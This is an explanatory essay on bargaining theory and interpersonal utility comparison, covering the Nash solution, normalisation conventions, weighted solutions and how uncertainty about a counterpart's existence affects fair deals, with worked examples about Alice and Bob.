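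With equal weights, maximizing the total gain gives Alice 0.75 of the cake, but equalizing the gains gives her 0.618, so equal weights don't satisfy both conditions. Raising Bob's weight brings the two shares closer together. Each unit of his gain then counts for more, so maximizing the weighted total gives Alice less, while equalizing the weighted gains gives her more because her gain has to match his. When Bob's weight is 1.155 times Alice's, both conditions give her two thirds of the cake.

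This is Alice's share under the Nash solution, and Matveenko proves in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining* that the two always coincide for smooth feasible sets of this kind. This holds because λ₁u₁ = λ₂u₂ makes each weight inversely proportional to that agent's gain. A small change in the division then leaves the weighted total unchanged exactly when one agent's gain rises by the same percentage as the other's falls, which is also the condition for the largest product of the gains.

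Matveenko also describes how a society might find these weights by trial and error. The society starts with some weights, finds the outcome that equalises the weighted gains, works out which weights would make that outcome efficient, and repeats the process with those weights. For the cake, starting from equal weights, Alice's share goes from 0.618 to 0.689, 0.655 and 0.672, and settles at two thirds. For some other feasible sets, the process doesn't settle.

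The ratio of 1.155 depends on the size of the cake, so it can't be a real comparison of how much Alice and Bob enjoy cake. If the cake were twice as large, with Alice's utility still equal to her share and Bob's still the square root of his, the ratio would rise to 1.63, though neither of them had changed. Shapley's weights are like an exchange rate between two currencies, which depends on what is for sale and doesn't show whose owners are happier. The 1988 reprint of *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* describes the comparisons as "implicit in the solution". So his answer belongs with the rules that do without comparison. It shows that the Nash solution is fair and efficient by a scale that the Nash solution itself creates, and is therefore not an independent test of it.

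### Range and variance

A convention fixes the scale before anyone looks for a deal. The simplest is *range normalisation*, which sets each agent's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1. Another is *variance normalisation*, which rescales each utility function so that all have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare such methods mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to treat each theory fairly, but they expect their arguments to apply to people's utilities as well. Their case against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the first theory as those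 ten billion lives are on the second, which implies that Sophie should let her family die. The method depends only on the two extremes of each theory's scale, so it favours a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Such a theory has a large variance for its range, so variance normalisation gives it less weight than range normalisation does.

They also reject the philosopher Andrew Sepielli's suggestion to equalise the distance between each agent's average option and best option. If one agent has nine options worth 1 and one worth 0, and a mirror-image agent has nine worth 0 and one worth 1, the distance from average to best is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Equalising these distances would give the first agent nine times the weight of the second.

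### The argument from equal influence

The positive case for normalising variance is that it gives every agent an equal say. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make this precise in two ways, the first of which is geometrical. An agent's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. If all the coordinates are equal, the agent is indifferent and doesn't affect how the options rank when utilities are summed. The distance from an agent's point to the nearest point of indifference can therefore measure the agent's influence, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The conclusion depends on using straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

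The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose a society maximises a weighted sum S of many utility functions, and we know almost nothing about S. We then add a tiny weight p for Alice, who prefers option A to option B by an amount Δ. Her weight changes the choice between them only if S ranked B ahead of A by less than about pΔ, so the chance of this is proportional to Δ. If it happens, she gains Δ. Her expected benefit from this pair of options is therefore proportional to Δ², and adding up Δ² over all pairs gives a multiple of the variance of her utility. If everyone's utility is normalised to have the same variance, a little extra weight is therefore worth the same to each person, measured on that normalised scale. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, and not the size of the benefit, we would equalise the average of Δ instead.

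The proof needs three assumptions of ignorance. First, relabelling the options must not change our beliefs about S, so that a near tie is equally likely for every pair. Second, our beliefs must not exclude any substantial region of possible values for S. Third, the chance that an option is available must not depend on which other options are available. The proof also needs two technical conditions, which keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite.

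These assumptions suit a voter who knows nothing about the rest of the electorate, but Alice may have some idea of what other agents want. If she expects nearly all of them to prefer A to B, her own preference between the two is unlikely to matter, while a preference on a divisive question may matter a great deal. Two agents with equal variances would then have unequal influence.

Variance normalisation also needs a list of options to average over. Using only the options currently available leads to cycles. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When only two options are available, any such method gives each agent's favourite the same score, so the option whose supporters have the larger total weight wins. Society then chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

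MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore average over every choice the agent might face, weighting each by its prior probability. They accept that this scale would often be hard to work out, because they want a standard of correctness, not a practical procedure. But in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalisation can still recommend a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory involved.

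### Armstrong's slug

Armstrong took part in an earlier search for the right scale at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he reports that range normalisation had the most good properties of the candidates, but calls it "a very silly one". In his example, a galactic republic trades with a slug that may own one leaf. Range normalisation makes both utility functions run from 0 to 1, which gives the slug a sizeable part of the galaxy's production.

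His alternative measures gains from the disagreement point and scales each by the most that the agent could gain if it also controlled everything the other does. Writing mᵢ for agent i's utility in that case, the rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

The republic could gain at most a leaf and the slug at most a galaxy, so a leaf counts as 1 for the republic and a galaxy counts as 1 for the slug. Armstrong adds up these scaled gains, so the republic's wishes dominate the sum. Kalai and Smorodinsky scale gains in a similar way but then equalise them.

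### What the scales do to Alice and Bob

In the earlier case, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. If one unit of Bob's utility counts as r units of Alice's, each of them maximises the weighted sum by spending r²/2 units of the resource on Bob and the rest on Alice. Alice's utility is then 15 − r² and Bob's is 2r. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16, so both gain only if r is between 1.58 and 2.24. The table's results for variance normalisation are based on the assumption that each agent is equally likely to divide its resource in any proportion.

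| | Value of r | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Nash solution | 1.9 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Range normalisation | 2.0 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.5 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Armstrong's rule | 1.1 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

Variance normalisation leaves Alice worse off than no deal, and Armstrong's rule does the same to Bob. Range normalisation benefits both of them here, but only because its value of r happens to fall in the right interval.

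Treutlein gives a smaller example in which range and variance both fail. Agent 1 chooses between a₁, which gives 0 utility to itself and −3 to agent 2, and b₁, which gives −1 to itself and 0 to agent 2. Agent 2 chooses between a₂, which gives 0 to agent 1 and 3 to itself, and b₂, which gives −3 to agent 1 and 2 to itself. Without an agreement, each agent prefers its first action whatever the other does, so they end up at (0, 0). Over the four possible outcomes, agent 1's average utility is −2 and agent 2's is 1. The table shows the sums after subtracting these averages.

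| Actions | Utilities | After subtracting averages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| a₁, b₂ | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) | −3 |
| b₁, a₂ | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| b₁, b₂ | (−4, 2) | (−2, 1) | −1 |

For both agents, the squared distances from the average add up to 10, so their variances are equal and dividing by them doesn't change the ranking. The normalised sum is highest at (−1, 3), where agent 1 loses 1 by joining and agent 2 gains 3. Both utility functions also have a range of 4, so range normalisation gives the same outcome. Armstrong's rule is undefined here because agent 1 already has the most it could get, so the rule would divide by zero.

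A defender of normalisation could object that this isn't a bargaining problem, because Agent 1 can never do better than 0 and so no deal benefits both agents. Treutlein's own formal model excludes such cases. But the objection doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who have many mutually beneficial deals available and still fail to reach one under two of the conventions.

### Equal influence or guaranteed gain

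The better defence is that equal influence doesn't guarantee anyone a gain. A voter on the losing side of a referendum had as much say as everybody else. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to stop one moral theory from dominating a person's decisions. Unlike a moral theory, Alice can withdraw if she is outvoted. Treutlein therefore requires any compromise to give everyone an expected gain, arguing that rational agents will otherwise decline to take part.

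Armstrong knew that his rule could select an outcome worth ½ to one agent and −¼ to the other. He argued that an agent who knows nothing about its future partners should accept this risk, because it is equally likely to be on either side of such a deal and so gains ⅛ on average. But the units of these fractions change from one partner to the next. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai describes an agent, Alice, who is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. All three value resources linearly. Armstrong's rule gives everything to the richer party, so Alice is as likely to lose all she owns as to gain almost nothing. Armstrong replied that he had assumed maximum ignorance about whom one might meet, and that with better information Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

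One can also maximise a normalised sum only over deals that leave nobody worse off. Variance normalisation then leaves Alice at 10 and raises Bob to 4.47, while Armstrong's rule leaves Bob at 3.16 and raises Alice to 12.5. In each case, one agent gets the whole benefit of cooperating. Five years after his proposal, Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) described the search for a principled way to scale each utility function separately as in a certain sense a failure.

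### Scales for agents nobody has observed

All these conventions take the list of possible outcomes as given. When Alice can't observe the other agents, she has to guess what they could do before she can set even her own scale, because her range depends partly on what they could do for her.

Suppose there might be a third agent, Carol, with 20 units that she could spend on Alice's aims or Bob's. Neither can do anything for her, and she doesn't intend to help them. Adding her to the list still extends Alice's range from 15 to 35 and Bob's from 7.6 to 14. Under range normalisation, r rises from 1.96 to 2.51. If Alice and Bob then divide their own 15 units at this rate, Alice ends up with 8.7, which is less than she would have had alone. The Nash solution changes when a newcomer joins the deal, but Carol doesn't affect it, because she stays outside the deal and does nothing to change the gains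 that Alice and Bob can make together.

One could make the range reflect how unlikely Carol is by using expected utilities, so that a 10% chance of her existing adds only a tenth of what she could contribute. The rate r is then 2.06, and both Alice and Bob still gain. But they now need to agree on the probability. If Alice thinks it is 10% and Bob thinks it is 50%, she will use 2.06 and he will use 2.32. They will then maximise different sums, and so waste some of what they could have gained.

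Variance normalisation faces the same difficulty more severely, because it needs a probability for every option, not just the extremes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that applying their method to several people requires one fixed set of probabilities for all of them, but reply that any attempt to combine the preferences of people with different beliefs faces this problem. Their reply is fair for people who can meet and agree on a set of probabilities, which Alice and Bob can't do.

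Even the way Alice counts options matters. If agent 2 in Treutlein's example has two slightly different ways of carrying out a₂, and each combination of actions gets equal probability, the previously equal variances become 2.25 for agent 1 and 2.47 for agent 2, although nothing important to either has changed. An observer could at least ask agent 2 whether the two versions are distinct. For unseen agents, the list itself is a guess, and it may have no natural divisions. Treutlein thinks there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of value systems, and warns that dividing it into a finite list of types might miss qualitatively new problems.

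## Should a counterpart count for more if it is powerful, and for less if it is unlikely to exist?

The Nash solution needs no common scale and never leaves anyone worse off than without a deal, but it gives every agent's gain the same importance. Alice might object that a Bob who probably doesn't exist should count for less than she does. A Bob with a galaxy's resources might demand to count for more. The *weighted Nash solution* can accommodate either demand, because it raises each agent's gain to a power, the agent's weight. With weights w₁ and w₂, it maximises

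(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

Only the ratio of the weights matters. Take the cake again, with Alice's utility equal to her share x and Bob's equal to √(1 − x). If her weight is 1 and his is q, the product is largest when

x = 1/(1 + q/2)

Equal weights give Alice two thirds of the cake, as before. Halving Bob's weight raises her share to 0.8, and doubling it lowers her share to a half. A weight acts as an exchange rate between percentage changes in the two gains. When Bob's weight is a half, the best division is the one at which giving Alice slightly more cake would raise her gain by half a percent for every percent that Bob's gain falls. However small his weight, Bob still gets some cake, because the product would be zero if his gain were zero.

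### One decision about a dollar

Dropping the symmetry axiom from Nash's theory leaves the weighted Nash solutions. Treutlein cites a result from the 1970s that any rule satisfying scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and giving every agent some gain, must be a weighted Nash solution with positive weights. The axioms do not determine the weights.

A single case is enough to fix the agents' weights. Suppose Alice and Bob are both indifferent to risk and have a dollar to divide, which they lose if they disagree. If their weights add up to 1, each agent's share of the dollar equals its weight. So anyone who thinks the dollar should be split 60:40 has chosen weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the axioms then settle every other bargain between the two.

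The proof follows Nash's but uses a triangle instead of a square. If utilities are scaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the weighted Nash outcome is (0.6, 0.4), any feasible set lies inside the triangle under the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. This triangle is the feasible set of the dollar problem, so by independence the solution to the dollar problem is also the solution for the smaller set.

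Anbarci and Sun (2013), in *Asymmetric Nash bargaining solutions*, need only two axioms, independence and an adapted form of midpoint domination. Midpoint domination requires that two agents each do at least as well as if a fair coin toss decided which of them got their way completely. The adapted version uses a biased coin, so an agent with a weight of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting its way. The cake division satisfies this condition, since with weights of two thirds and one third, Alice gets 80% of her maximum and Bob gets 45% of his.

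### What makes an agent powerful?

Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* distinguishes bargaining ability, which is skill at arguing one's case, from bargaining power, which is the ability to help or hurt others and to withstand their threats. Nash assumed equal ability, which is the usual defence of the symmetry axiom. Power can affect a bargain in several ways, most of which don't involve the parties' weights.

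Patience affects the weights. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution both when the bargainers dislike delay and when talks might collapse. But if each refusal reduces Bob's utility by twice as large a fraction as Alice's, the proposals converge on the outcome that maximises x²√(1 − x). Alice's weight is then twice Bob's, and she gets 0.8 of the cake. A patient agent gets a larger weight only where there are offers to refuse, so this doesn't apply to agents in separate rooms.

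Resources change the feasible set. When Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5, the Nash solution gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. If Bob also had 10 units, he could get 4.5 on his own instead of 3.2, and the Nash solution would give Alice 12.6 and Bob 5.4. His extra resources benefit both of them, even with equal weights. Raising his weight as well would reward him twice for the same units.

Equal weights can reward an agent for resources it doesn't have. The Nash solution depends only on the combined feasible set and the disagreement point, not on who makes the gains possible. Treutlein considers this a defect of the anonymity axiom, because he thinks fairness should depend on the relative size of the agents' contributions.

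An agent that can do well without a deal has a high disagreement utility. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) states that under all the major bargaining solutions, an agent never does worse when its own disagreement utility rises. The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* likewise advises bargainers to improve their best alternative to an agreement.

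The Nash solution depends heavily on which alternative is used as the disagreement point. Suppose Bob has a job offer that would give him a utility of 0.5, the same as a quarter of the cake. If he ends up in the job whenever talks collapse, his disagreement utility is 0.5 and the Nash solution cuts Alice's share from 0.67 to 0.41. If he can only take the job by walking out of talks that would otherwise continue, Alice can ignore it, because the division without the offer already gives him a utility of 0.58, more than the job would. Van Damme and Lang credit Binmore and colleagues with the principle that an outside option nobody would use has no effect.

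Alice may also not know how good Bob's alternatives are. Van Damme and Lang imagine two people deciding who gets an indivisible dollar, with each getting 25 cents if they fail to agree. If they knew each other's attitudes to risk, standard solutions would give the more cautious person a better chance of the dollar, because a certain 25 cents is worth more to that person. But if each knows only that the other would prefer a coin toss to disagreement, a symmetric rule that always produces an efficient agreement must toss a fair coin, whatever their attitudes. This is because everybody would claim to be cautious if that improved their chances.

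This explanation is enough when the two people's disagreement utilities are statistically independent. Van Damme and Lang prove that the conclusion also holds when they are correlated, provided that the Pareto optimal outcomes form a straight line and every combination of utilities is possible. The conclusion can fail if the utilities are correlated and the Pareto optimal outcomes form a curve. Where it holds, bargainers can reward a strong but unverifiable alternative only by accepting some risk of an inefficient outcome.

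Some models derive the disagreement point from power. Sákovics and a co-author start from how the parties would resolve an open conflict, and treat the final deal as the limit of a series of partial agreements that each reflect the parties' relative power. The deal may then look like a weighted Nash solution even though nobody has chosen weights. Agents can also use threats to worsen each other's disagreement utility, which raises further problems.

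### Copies act as weight

Numbers are another source of power. Suppose there are two Bobs, who have the same utility function and enjoy the same piece of cake together. The ordinary Nash solution for the three agents maximises x · √(1 − x) · √(1 − x), which equals x(1 − x), so Alice gets half. She would also get half against a single Bob with a weight of 2. Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that the weighted Nash solutions are the ones that result from applying the ordinary solution to copies of the agents. For example, three Alices and two Bobs divide things as one Alice with a weight of 3 and one Bob with a weight of 2 would.

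Treutlein uses a case of this kind to compare the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Agents 1 and 2 share a utility function, and agent 3 has a different one. Without cooperation, each agent produces 1 unit of utility for its own goal. Agents 1 and 2 benefit from each other's efforts, so the disagreement point is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces 1 more unit, which can go to the pair's goal or to agent 3's.

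Each of the three agents could gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal gains. Half of the surplus goes to the pair's goal, and the outcome is (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution maximises s · s · (1 − s), where s is the share of the surplus that goes to the pair's goal. This gives s = 2/3 and the outcome (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein prints 2.3 for agent 3, but this must be a slip, because agent 3 starts at 1 and can gain at most 1.

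Treutlein prefers the Nash outcome because three agents with three different goals would each get a third of the surplus, and he sees no reason for two of them to lose out when their goals coincide. Agent 3 could answer that agents 1 and 2 each gain 0.67 while it gains only 0.33. Treutlein is comparing how much of the surplus is used on behalf of each agent, whereas agent 3 is comparing how much each agent gains. These measures differ when agents share a goal.

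### Where doubt can enter

If Bob exists only with probability q, the obvious adjustment is to multiply his gain by q, but this doesn't change the split. The product becomes x · q√(1 − x), which is largest at the same x as before, so Alice still gets two thirds whether Bob is nearly certain to exist or has a one-in-a-million chance. This follows from scale invariance, because multiplying all of Bob's gains by q only changes his units.

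Doubt about whether Bob exists can therefore affect the outcome only by changing what *other* agents expect to receive from him or by changing his weight. To separate these two effects in the example with 10 and 5 units, suppose Alice certainly exists, Bob exists with probability one half, and both know this.

| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on Alice | Alice's expected gain | Bob's gain if he exists |
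|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob certainly exists | 1.85 | 3.15 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| Even odds, equal weights | 0.69 | 2.24 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Even odds, Bob's weight halved | 0.65 | 2.42 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, the doubt about Bob's existence already reduces Alice's spending on him by more than half, because a partner who may not exist has less to offer her. Halving his weight then reduces his share of the remaining gains because of the same doubt, and this second reduction needs its own justification.

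### Harsanyi and Selten's weights

The main justification comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). They consider two players who each know their own type but have only probabilities for the other's type. An outcome lists an expected utility for each type of each player, calculated from what that type knows. In effect, every possible type bargains as a separate agent.

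Harsanyi and Selten keep versions of Nash's axioms and add two more, which Treutlein sets out. One requires the deal to stay the same when a type is split in two over a detail that doesn't matter. Suppose Bob's planet is equally likely to have one moon or two, and nothing else depends on this. We could describe Bob as one type or as two. If every type had a weight of 1, describing him as two would give him half of the cake instead of a third, because √(1 − x) would appear twice in the product. To prevent this, the weights of the two types have to add up to the weight of the original type, as they do when each type's weight is its probability.

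The other new axiom is about mixing probabilities. If two assignments of probabilities to the same types, with the same feasible set, give the same solution, then any average of the two assignments must also give that solution. If Alice and Bob would make the same deal under either of two sets of odds, they have no reason to change it when they are unsure which set is right.

Together the axioms imply that the solution maximises the product, over all types t of both players, of

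(x_t − d_t)^p(t)

where x_t is the expected utility of type t, d_t is its disagreement utility and p(t) is its prior probability.

The theorem doesn't quite cover a Bob who may not exist, because it assumes that the probabilities of each player's types add up to 1, which means that every player exists. The natural fix is to leave Bob's absence out of the product, so that the weights of his possible types add up to the probability that he exists. If his absence were counted as another type, its factor would be zero, since an absent Bob has nothing to gain, and the whole product would then be zero. The theorem also covers only two players. Treutlein applies its weights to many players and expects the derivation to carry over, but hasn't proved that it does.

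In this scheme Alice's weight is also a prior probability, so it isn't 1 just because she knows she exists. If she and Bob each had a 50% prior probability of existing, their weights would be equal and she would get two thirds of the cake. Bob counts for less than Alice only if he was less likely to exist than she was.

### A common type and a rare one

Treutlein works through a case with a very large number of agents. Each is independently of type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 with probability 1/4. An agent can produce *a* units of utility for type 1 and *b* for type 2, as long as *a*² + *b*² is at most 1. It can therefore produce 1 unit for one type by devoting itself entirely to that type's aims, or about 0.71 for each by splitting evenly. Because there are so many agents, what an agent does for itself hardly affects its total utility, so we can measure each type's utility by what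 it expects from a randomly chosen agent.

Without a deal, each agent serves its own type, so type 1 gets 0.75 and type 2 gets 0.25. In the compromise, every agent chooses the same a and b, which are then the utilities of type 1 and type 2. With the prior probabilities as weights, the solution maximises (a − 0.75)^¾ · (b − 0.25)^¼.

| | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
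| Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 0.48 |

An agent of type 2 gives up more in its own region than an agent of type 1 does, producing only 0.39 for its own aims instead of 1. It still benefits, because three quarters of the other agents are of type 1 and now also produce 0.39 for it.

This deal raises the rare type's utility by 55% and the common type's by 23%. Maximizing the sum of all the agents' utilities would instead lead to 0.95 and 0.32, a rise of about 26% for each type. Giving the two types equal weight would nearly double the rare type's utility.

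The choice of weights matters more when a type is rarer. If type 2 had a probability of 1%, it would get 0.010 without a deal, 0.016 with prior weights and 0.085 with equal weights. An agent that has so far served only one aim gives up very little of it when it first starts to serve another, so the last figure is less extravagant than it may seem. Equal weights become harder to defend when thousands of conceivable types, each with a probability of 1% or less, have the same claim.

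### Is this fair to an unlikely agent that does exist?

In Treutlein's example, the gain of a type 2 agent counts for a third as much as the gain of a type 1 agent. A type 2 agent might object that it is no less real. Treutlein answers that a more probable type can be expected to occupy more universes. About three quarters of all agents in his example are of type 1, so each type's weight matches its share of the agents, as in Kalai's result about copies. If the two types had equal weights, each type 2 agent would have three times the influence of a type 1 agent.

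This answer doesn't work for Alice and Bob. If only two rooms exist and Bob turns out to be in his, Alices don't outnumber him. Yet if Alice was certain to exist and Bob had a 50% chance, weighting them by those prior probabilities gives him a fifth of the cake instead of a third. He could reasonably object that the chance of his being absent is irrelevant to how they should divide the cake when he is present.

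However, a low weight doesn't always mean a small share. Suppose that one of two Bobs is certainly in the other room, the likely one with a probability of 90% and the unlikely one with 10%, and that Alice can see which Bob she faces before they cut the cake. Both Bobs have the usual utility function. With prior weights, each Bob would get a third of the cake if he were the one there. The unlikely Bob has only a ninth of the likely Bob's weight, but Alice also expects to lose only a ninth as much by promising him cake, because she rarely has to deliver, so the two effects cancel. With equal weights for the two Bobs, the unlikely one would get the entire cake and the likely one a fifth of it.

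In this setting, prior weights therefore make the treatment even. The cancellation works only if Alice can wait and see who exists. If she has to spend her resources without ever finding out, a gift to an unlikely Bob uses as much of them as a gift to a likely one, and his low weight does reduce what he gets.

A further test is whether an agent can manipulate its weight. The splitting axiom prevents an agent from doing so by describing itself as several types, but not by making copies of itself. In the example of the shared goal, agent 3 could copy itself once to raise its goal's share of the surplus from a third to a half. If agents 1 and 2 each responded by making a copy, that share would return to a third, and all three agents would have used up resources on copying.

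How far this is a problem in a large world depends on what counts as an agent. Treutlein treats each causally separate universe, with the civilisation in it, as one player, so a civilisation that fills its own universe with copies of itself gains no weight. If we count minds instead, the copies do add weight. Even then, copies that an agent makes now can't change a prior probability that others have already estimated. But those others could expect civilisations of a certain type to multiply and give that type more weight as a result, which would reward a general tendency to copy oneself.

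### Fair shares once the types are known

Alice and Bob might avoid giving types weights of their own by waiting until they know each other's types and then applying the ordinary Nash solution. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives an example that shows what is wrong with planning to do this. A laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier have to agree on how to divide future profits. The supplier will have either an old or a new chip, and the manufacturer either old or new components. Each knows its own situation and thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new hardware. What each company has becomes public before they divide the money.

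Profits are $12 million with old components and either chip. With new components, profits are $9 million if the chip is old and $15 million if it is new. The manufacturer is indifferent to risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment. These preferences match Alice's and Bob's, so the Nash solution gives the supplier a third of whatever the profit turns out to be. The table shows this payment and two alternatives for each case, in millions of dollars.

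| Chip, components | Nash after types are known | Harsanyi-Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old, new | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New, old | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New, new | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

When the supplier has an old chip, the Nash plan pays it 3 or 4, depending on the manufacturer's components. The supplier would prefer a guaranteed 3.5. The manufacturer doesn't mind bearing the risk, so both could do better by agreeing in advance on a payment close to 3.5. A rule that is efficient in each case can therefore be inefficient at the time of bargaining. De Clippel and colleagues show that this happens in nearly all smooth problems of this kind.

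The other two plans avoid the waste. Under all three, the manufacturer expects $8 million whichever components it has, so it has no reason to prefer one plan over another. The plans differ in how they treat the two possible suppliers. Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays both the same. The last column comes from *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984), which generalises the Nash solution differently. It gives each possible supplier a third of the total profit that supplier can expect, and this total is $10.5 million with an old chip and $13.5 million with a new one.

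Myerson's method resembles Shapley's derivation of weights from the bargaining problem, except that every type gets its own scale. In the version that de Clippel and colleagues use, where types become public, the deal must maximise the total of the rescaled utilities in every possible situation. Each type must also expect half of that total, averaged over the situations it considers possible. Myerson derives the solution from three axioms. The first extends the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires the solution to give each agent an equal chance of dictating the outcome when it is clear what each would demand as dictator. The third, probability invariance, roughly means that probabilities may matter only when multiplied by utilities, so a prior probability cannot enter as a separate exponent.

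Myerson's solution and prior weights give very different results when Bob may not exist. Suppose there is a cake to divide only if Bob exists, and the probability that he does is one half. In Myerson's solution, Alice must expect half of the rescaled total. The possibility that Bob is absent shrinks both the amount she expects and that total by the same factor, so the probability cancels. If Bob exists, he gets a third of the cake in Myerson's solution and a fifth with prior weights.

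De Clippel and colleagues also offer a strategic argument for Myerson's solution. In their game, two bargainers each propose a contract, then privately decide whether to be conciliatory or insist on their own terms. If both are conciliatory, a fair coin decides which contract they sign. If only one insists, they probably sign that bargainer's contract, but they risk getting nothing. If both insist, they get nothing. Under mild conditions, as the risk when only one insists approaches zero, every efficient outcome that conciliatory bargainers can reach in equilibrium is a Myerson solution. This excludes Harsanyi and Selten's solution. A supplier that knows it has a new chip has little reason to accept a lower payment for the sake of the supplier it might have been. But the argument assumes that the bargainers really negotiate and that their types become public, and neither is true of agents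 in separate rooms.

When types never become public, an agent may have to consider types that it isn't. Salamanca gives the example of a seller whose goods are worth $5 to her if their quality is high and nothing if it is low. The buyer values them at $5 more than she does, but can't observe the quality and puts the chance of high quality at 40%. He would therefore pay up to $7, their average value to him. If the seller could dictate terms and her goods were poor, she would like to charge $7. But if she asked for $7 only when her goods were poor, the buyer would infer from the price that they were poor and refuse, since poor goods are worth only $5 to him.

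Salamanca, following Myerson, argues that the seller should instead ask for the buyer's full value in either case, $10 for good quality and $5 for poor. The sale goes through only half the time when she claims good quality, so she gains nothing by lying about poor goods. Compared with a price of $7, this raises her expected gain from $2 to $2.50 if the goods are good, and lowers it from $7 to $5 if they are poor. The less likely type's preferred plan is chosen because it is the one the buyer can accept whatever he infers about the goods. How much a possible type counts here therefore depends on what others can safely believe as well as on its probability. Salamanca extends this approach to more than two agents, in a solution that agrees with Myerson's when there are two.

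Someone who finds both sides persuasive could leave Bob's weight open within a range. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) studies rules that do this. One of them rejects an outcome only if some other outcome has a higher weighted product for every weight in the range. If Bob's weight may be anything from half of Alice's to the same as hers, this rule keeps every division that gives her between 0.67 and 0.8 of the cake.

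Such rules violate the usual form of independence for rules that may pick several outcomes. Suppose a rule picks both a and b because neither is clearly better, and then a new option c appears that beats a but not b. It seems sensible to drop a and keep b and c, but the usual axiom forbids this. Nakada and Nakamura weaken the axiom to allow it, and prove that the resulting rules always include every outcome of some weighted Nash solution. If the rule also treats the agents symmetrically, it always includes the ordinary Nash outcome. An arbitrator might welcome having several outcomes to choose from, but Alice and Bob would still have to choose the same one without talking to each other.

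An agent's preference between prior weights and Myerson's solution can also depend on whether it knows its own type yet. Before the supplier learns which chip it will have, it prefers Harsanyi and Selten's plan, because it would rather have a certain $4 million than an even chance of $3.5 million or $4.5 million. Once it knows that it has the new chip, it prefers Myerson's plan, which gives it $4.5 million.

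## Does it matter whether the deal is judged before or after an agent knows it exists?

The chip supplier preferred one plan before it learned which chip it had, and another plan afterwards. Agents that exist can't undo their knowledge that they exist, but they can ask which deal they would have wanted before they knew. Economists distinguish between people's preferences *ex ante*, before an uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, after it is resolved (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). The principle that society should respect unanimous preferences therefore has two versions. When the uncertainty is about who exists, the choice between these versions can determine whether Alice gives Bob a lot or almost nothing.

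### The double decrease

Suppose Alice can give up x²/2 of her own utility to raise Bob's by x, and Bob can do the same for her. The first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper, and each further bit takes more. Their positions are symmetric and they reason alike, so each expects the other to give as much as they do.

If both agents certainly exist and each gives x, each gains x − x²/2 overall. This is largest at x = 1, where each loses 1/2 by giving and receives 1, and so gains 1/2.

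Now suppose that each exists with probability q, independently of the other. Alice knows that she exists, so she is sure to pay for her gift, but she receives Bob's only with probability q. Her expected gain is

qx − x²/2

which is largest at x = q. She therefore gives q, at a cost of q²/2, and expects q² in return, so she gains q²/2. At even odds that is 1/8, a quarter of what she would gain if Bob were certain to exist. If q is one in ten, it is 1/200, or 1% of that amount.

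Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". A partner who is unlikely to exist is less likely to deliver, so each partner also gives less. Doubts about Bob's reliability have the same effect if he has matching doubts about Alice.

In a larger group, halving each partner's chance of existing reduces Alice's gain more than halving the number of partners. Suppose n other agents certainly exist, and Alice loses x²/2 for each one to whom she gives x. She gives 1 to each and has a net gain of n/2, so halving the number of partners halves her gain. She gains 5 from ten certain partners but only 2.5 from twenty partners who each have a 50% chance of existing, even though the expected number of partners is ten in both cases.

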